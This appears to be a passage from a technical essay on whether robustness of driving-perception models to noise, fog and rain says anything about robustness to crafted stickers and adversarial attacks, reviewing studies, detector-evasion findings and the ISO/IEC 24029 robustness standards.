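If a framework treats crafted inputs only as natural variation, a developer can satisfy it with tests in rain, fog and dirt. Those tests would also be evidence of robustness to attacks if models that cope with bad conditions usually coped with stickers designed to fool them. Researchers have found a link between robustness to random noise and robustness to attacks, but failing a noise test is stronger evidence that a model is vulnerable than passing one is that it is safe. For weather, the link is weak or absent.

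### What errors in random noise imply

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) makes the best case that robustness to natural variation and robustness to crafted inputs are linked. It argues that if a model sometimes errs on randomly noisy images, crafted inputs that cause errors must exist close to the clean image, and that this can be explained without assuming any unusual property of neural networks.

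The argument is easiest to follow for a flat decision boundary. Take a photograph that the model reads correctly, and suppose that all errors lie beyond a flat surface at distance d. Distance here means the length of a change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. Now add independent random noise with standard deviation σ to each value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however many values the image has. The model errs when this part exceeds d, so the error rate μ is

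μ = Φ(−d/σ), which gives d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

With σ = 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the boundary is about 0.23 away. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, three per pixel, so typical noise has length 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. The nearest error is therefore almost 170 times closer than a typical noisy image. The noise is spread over 150,528 directions, so hardly any of it points towards the boundary, whereas an attacker can put the whole change in that direction. If such a change affected all values equally, each would move by only 0.0006.

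Sampling more noise barely helps to rule out nearby errors. The table assumes σ = 0.1, a flat boundary and a test in which the model makes no mistakes.

| Noisy versions of one photograph | Error rate below (95% confidence) | Nearest error at least |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.23 away |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.37 away |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 0.48 away |

Ten thousand times as many tests only double the distance.

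Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on image classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the model erred 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error with a step-by-step attack. Most distances were close to the prediction, but there were exceptions. For a photograph of a panda, the formula predicted a particular wrong label at distance 0.246. The search found that label at 0.189, but a search for any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

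A theorem shows that, for a decision boundary of any shape, a model with error rate μ in Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ has a median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error of at most −σ Φ⁻¹(μ). Only a flat boundary reaches that limit. A high error rate in noise therefore proves that crafted errors are close to at least half of noisy images. A low error rate does not prove that they are far away, because the boundary can have a thin spike that random noise almost never hits but an attacker can find.

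Developers can still use noise as a quick check on a proposed defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy in noise. But the relation concerns faint changes across the whole image. Their search stopped at changes of length 1, whereas a 20 by 20 pixel greyscale sticker that changes each pixel by 0.8 produces a change of length 16.

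Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, question whether ordinary test errors and errors on crafted inputs are alike. In a controlled visual task, ordinary test errors were mostly hard cases near the true boundary between classes, while crafted errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Training with random noise removed most of the obvious ones. Noise training can therefore help against attacks even if ordinary test errors do not show where the crafted ones are.

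### Training for natural variation, then attacking

Fog and rain are not random noise, so the formula does not apply to them. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) gives a direct test. The researchers trained classifiers with several kinds of data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images. They then measured errors on common corruptions, such as blur, noise and fog, and under attack. One attack limited the total length of the change and the other limited the change to any single value. The results for the small images of CIFAR-10 include these:

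| Training | Errors on corruptions | Errors under attack, total length limited | Errors under attack, each value limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.5% | 77.7% | 98.5% |
| AugMix | 15.2% | 70.7% | 99.6% |
| RandAug | 19.7% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| PixMix | 10.6% | 65.2% | 99.5% |

PixMix, which blends training images with unrelated pictures, removed about two thirds of the errors on corruptions. It removed about a sixth of the errors under the first attack and none under the second, although there was plenty of room for improvement. On another dataset, a reduced version of ImageNet, PixMix cut the error rate on corruptions from 74.6% to 61.5% but raised it under the first attack from 57.9% to 63.6%. The researchers take their results as evidence that suitable augmentation improves robustness in general. The figures support this for corruptions and partly for the first attack, but not for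 the second.

For a car, object detectors matter more than classifiers. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), from the University of Mannheim and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, compared 61 detectors on everyday photographs. The researchers recorded each detector's worst score over a range of corruptions, including fog, snow and motion blur, and its score under attacks of up to 20 steps. Detectors that did well on ordinary images also tended to do well on corrupted ones, but the researchers found no correlation between corruption scores and attack scores.

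They warn that this last comparison is hard to interpret, because almost every detector failed completely on a few corruptions and the worst scores were all very low, but average scores gave consistent findings. Among 76 segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image, the study found a positive but not strong correlation, and only for attacks with a limited total length. A developer who chose the detector that performs best in fog would have little reason to expect it to perform best under attack.

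### Training against attacks, then testing in bad weather

Transfer in the opposite direction also matters, because a developer might train on crafted inputs and hope to cover weather as well. An early study by Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training (training on crafted inputs) improved accuracy under noise and blur but reduced it in fog and low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, accuracy was 55.3% with adversarial training and 85.7% with ordinary training.

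*Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) reported that training on crafted images raised one object detector's mean average precision on corrupted photographs by 2.7 points, though the method aimed mainly to improve accuracy on clean images. *COCO-O* (2023), however, found that a detector designed to resist attacks generalised poorly to natural distribution shifts.

In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 19,610 clear images of 14 kinds of traffic sign and tested it in five strengths of snow and rain. They trained some versions on crafted pixel changes of up to 8/255 per value, and others on simulated bad weather from a generative model. The weather was chosen either at random or by a search for the conditions that misled the network most.

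| Training | Accuracy in the heaviest rain |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.9% |
| Crafted pixel changes | 54.0% |
| AugMix | 29.7% |
| Random simulated weather | 66.1% |
| Worst simulated weather | 70.2% |

The last two rows are for training at moderate strength, which worked better in rain than training at full strength. Training on crafted pixel changes did not help. AugMix, which halved the corruption errors on CIFAR-10, performed by far the worst here.

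The last row also shows why the meaning of "adversarial" in a standard or test report needs checking. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues call this method model-based adversarial training, and it looks for a maximum loss, as in the worst-case formula. But the set A contains only snow and rain, so success is not evidence of robustness to stickers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the term even more broadly, for training on ordinary blur and noise. Models that trained on blur improved on blurred images but hardly changed on noisy ones, and vice versa. Given how little robustness carried over between blur and noise, a developer has little reason to assume that robustness to fog will protect against an attack.

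Protection against attacks on one type of object may not extend to another. *AdROD* (2026) compared defences for stop-sign detection. A detector trained on attacks against stop signs performed about as well as the study's own defence, but one trained on attacks against pedestrians did much worse.

### Monitors and attackers who know about them

A developer could concede all this and rely on a monitor that flags unusual inputs, as SMIRK does. Let s(x) be the monitor's score for how unusual an input is, and τ the score above which it raises an alarm. An attacker who knows the monitor solves a slightly harder problem than before:

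maximise L(h(a(x)), y) over all a in A for which s(a(x)) ≤ τ.

The monitor removes some of the attacker's options, but if any remaining option fools the model, the loss for that photograph is still 1. Tests using attacks that were designed without considering the monitor therefore overstate the protection. This problem has been familiar since Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper on bypassing ten detection methods, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, which Ford and colleagues cite.

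Newer monitors can separate attacks from harmless noise quite well. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports 96.4% accuracy for a detector of crafted inputs in a test with natural noise on small images. That figure does not cover attacks designed to evade the detector too. False alarms would also matter in a car. If half the test images were attacks, the published precision and recall imply an alarm on about 3% of harmless images, or nearly one a second for a camera running at 30 frames a second.

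Attackers can also make a crafted input look ordinary. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes DiffSign, which uses an image generator to design natural-looking altered signs. This weakens defences that rely on the typical features of adversarial patches. Most of the defences in the study stopped some of the attacks at their strongest settings. One monitor detected altered signs without text but missed those with text. DiffSign took 27 minutes to generate an attack, compared with 47 for SIB and 63 for FTE, two of the older methods that Wang and colleagues tried on production cars.

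*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) describes crafted damage that closely resembles the ordinary ageing of a sign. The researchers printed a 50 speed-limit sign with this damage, photographed it indoors and outdoors from several distances and angles, and found that it still misled a sign classifier. Two methods that clean up the image before classification helped considerably, but the researchers see much room for improvement. A monitor used on real roads must accept worn signs, so it may accept this one too.

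### How the physical world limits an attacker

A developer might reply that these experiments give the attacker too much freedom. Many of them alter a digital image directly and separately for each photograph. Someone with a sticker has to choose one design, and it has to work as the car approaches, in whatever light and weather there is. The attacker then achieves only

max E[ L(h(a(x)), y) ], with the maximum over all a in A and (x, y) drawn from the views of one sign.

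The worst-case formula in the introduction has the maximum inside the average, so the attacker can pick a new sticker for every view. The value here, with one sticker for all views, is never higher and often lower. Suppose the four photographs in the introduction's example were views of the same sign. If the same sticker fools the model in the first three, the attacker succeeds in 75% of views, as before. If each of those three needs a different sticker, the best single sticker succeeds in 25%. This is still far above the 1% for stickers placed at random, so evidence about random stickers would still be misleading.

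*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) confirms that viewing angle, light and weather can greatly weaken a patch. The researchers simulate these conditions while designing the patch, as an attacker could, and use two publicly available kinds of detector at once. They report better results than earlier methods.

Tracking over time narrows the choice further. The defence in *AdROD* predicts where a previously detected stop sign should appear next and reacts if it vanishes. In one test, the patch had no effect while the car was far away. When it began to work at frame 126, the system registered that the sign was missing and switched on a stronger defence. The study also cites earlier work suggesting that a car breaks a traffic rule only if detection fails over many frames. However, a sticker that works from the first visible frame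 would not trigger this defence, because the tracker would have no earlier detection of the sign.

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, studied the use of past frames in driving scenes, where a model combines six camera views into a map of the surroundings as seen from above. Under artificial noise, they compared four ways of finding vehicles on this map, scoring each by the overlap between predicted and true areas:

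| Method | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Current frame only | 15.5% |
| Past and current frames combined by attention | 20.2% |
| Past and current frames combined step by step | 22.3% |
| Prediction from past frames, without the current one | 30.1% |

The best method ignored the corrupted image and relied on prediction. Zhuo and colleagues explain that combining frames directly can carry forward a persistent disturbance, such as a sticker on a sign. Prediction alone would miss a car that suddenly drives into view, so their full system also uses some information from the current frame. They tested it against seven natural disturbances and three attacks and report gains against both kinds. This is a better result for transfer than most, but the design checks each frame against an expected scene, and the researchers established the gain under attack by testing attacks directly.

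Zhuo and colleagues also note that additional sensors help only as far as those sensors are reliable.

These limits are good reasons to expect fewer successful attacks on a whole car than on a model alone, but a fog test still doesn't show how the car would handle an attack. The developer has to show that the tracker, the second sensor or the map still works when an attacker has designed the sticker with that component in mind.

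### What the ISO/IEC 24029 series measures

The ISO/IEC 24029 series, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, offers methods for producing such evidence in any industry. Part 1 (2021), a technical report, sorts the methods into three groups. Statistical methods check whether a measured property reaches a target. Formal methods check whether a property can be proved for every input in a defined set. Empirical methods use field trials and expert judgement. ISO notes that known measures against adversarial examples work only to a certain degree.

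ISO's Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods. Its stability property is the extent to which a network's output stays the same as the input varies over a domain. BSI describes the aim as proving properties over whole domains, not just isolated inputs. The domain can still be small, as in ISO's example of proving that a network recognises a car in every version of a photograph rotated by up to 5 degrees. ISO contrasts such local proofs with global ones, which cover all possible inputs but are harder to specify for pixels. A formal check can end with a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

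Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft, and ISO lists the members' vote on it as finished. The public draft (2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness from robustness to distribution shift, so a result for one does not automatically count as a result for the other. One measure it suggests for adversarial robustness is the misclassification rate under attacks up to a fixed maximum size. Its definition of adversarial robustness refers to "slight perturbations", which may not include a sticker that greatly changes a few pixels.

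Under the draft, a developer must set a threshold in advance, and a system counts as robust for a given property if its performance drops by less than that threshold. One of ISO's examples is a test with random noise. A model that lost one percentage point of accuracy at σ = 0.1 might easily pass, even though a crafted input at a distance of about 0.23 could cause an error. Another example uses crafted inputs, but its result depends on the attack. The draft names the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which takes a single step, and Projected Gradient Descent, which takes many and usually finds more errors.

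ISO acknowledges in the draft that statistical methods based on sampling are "not sound", meaning that they give no guarantee. Their results and those of the formal methods support different claims:

| Result | Average-case claim | Worst-case claim |
|---|---|---|
| Low error rate in sampled noise or weather | Supports it for the conditions sampled | Does not support it |
| High error rate under an attack search | Does not settle it | Disproves it for the changes the search used |
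| Low error rate under an attack search | Does not settle it | Weak support, since a better search may succeed |
| Local proofs for a random sample of photographs | Supports it for conditions inside the proven domain | Supports it for changes inside the proven domain |
| Inconclusive formal check | Does not settle it | Does not settle it |

The fourth row assumes that the model's original answers are correct and that the domain suits the claim. A proof for rotations of up to 5 degrees covers the worst rotation in that range, but it doesn't cover stickers. If a formal check over all possible sticker patterns is inconclusive, an attack search over the same patterns is the best remaining evidence. The assurance argument should include the search method, its running time and whether it took the car's monitors into account.
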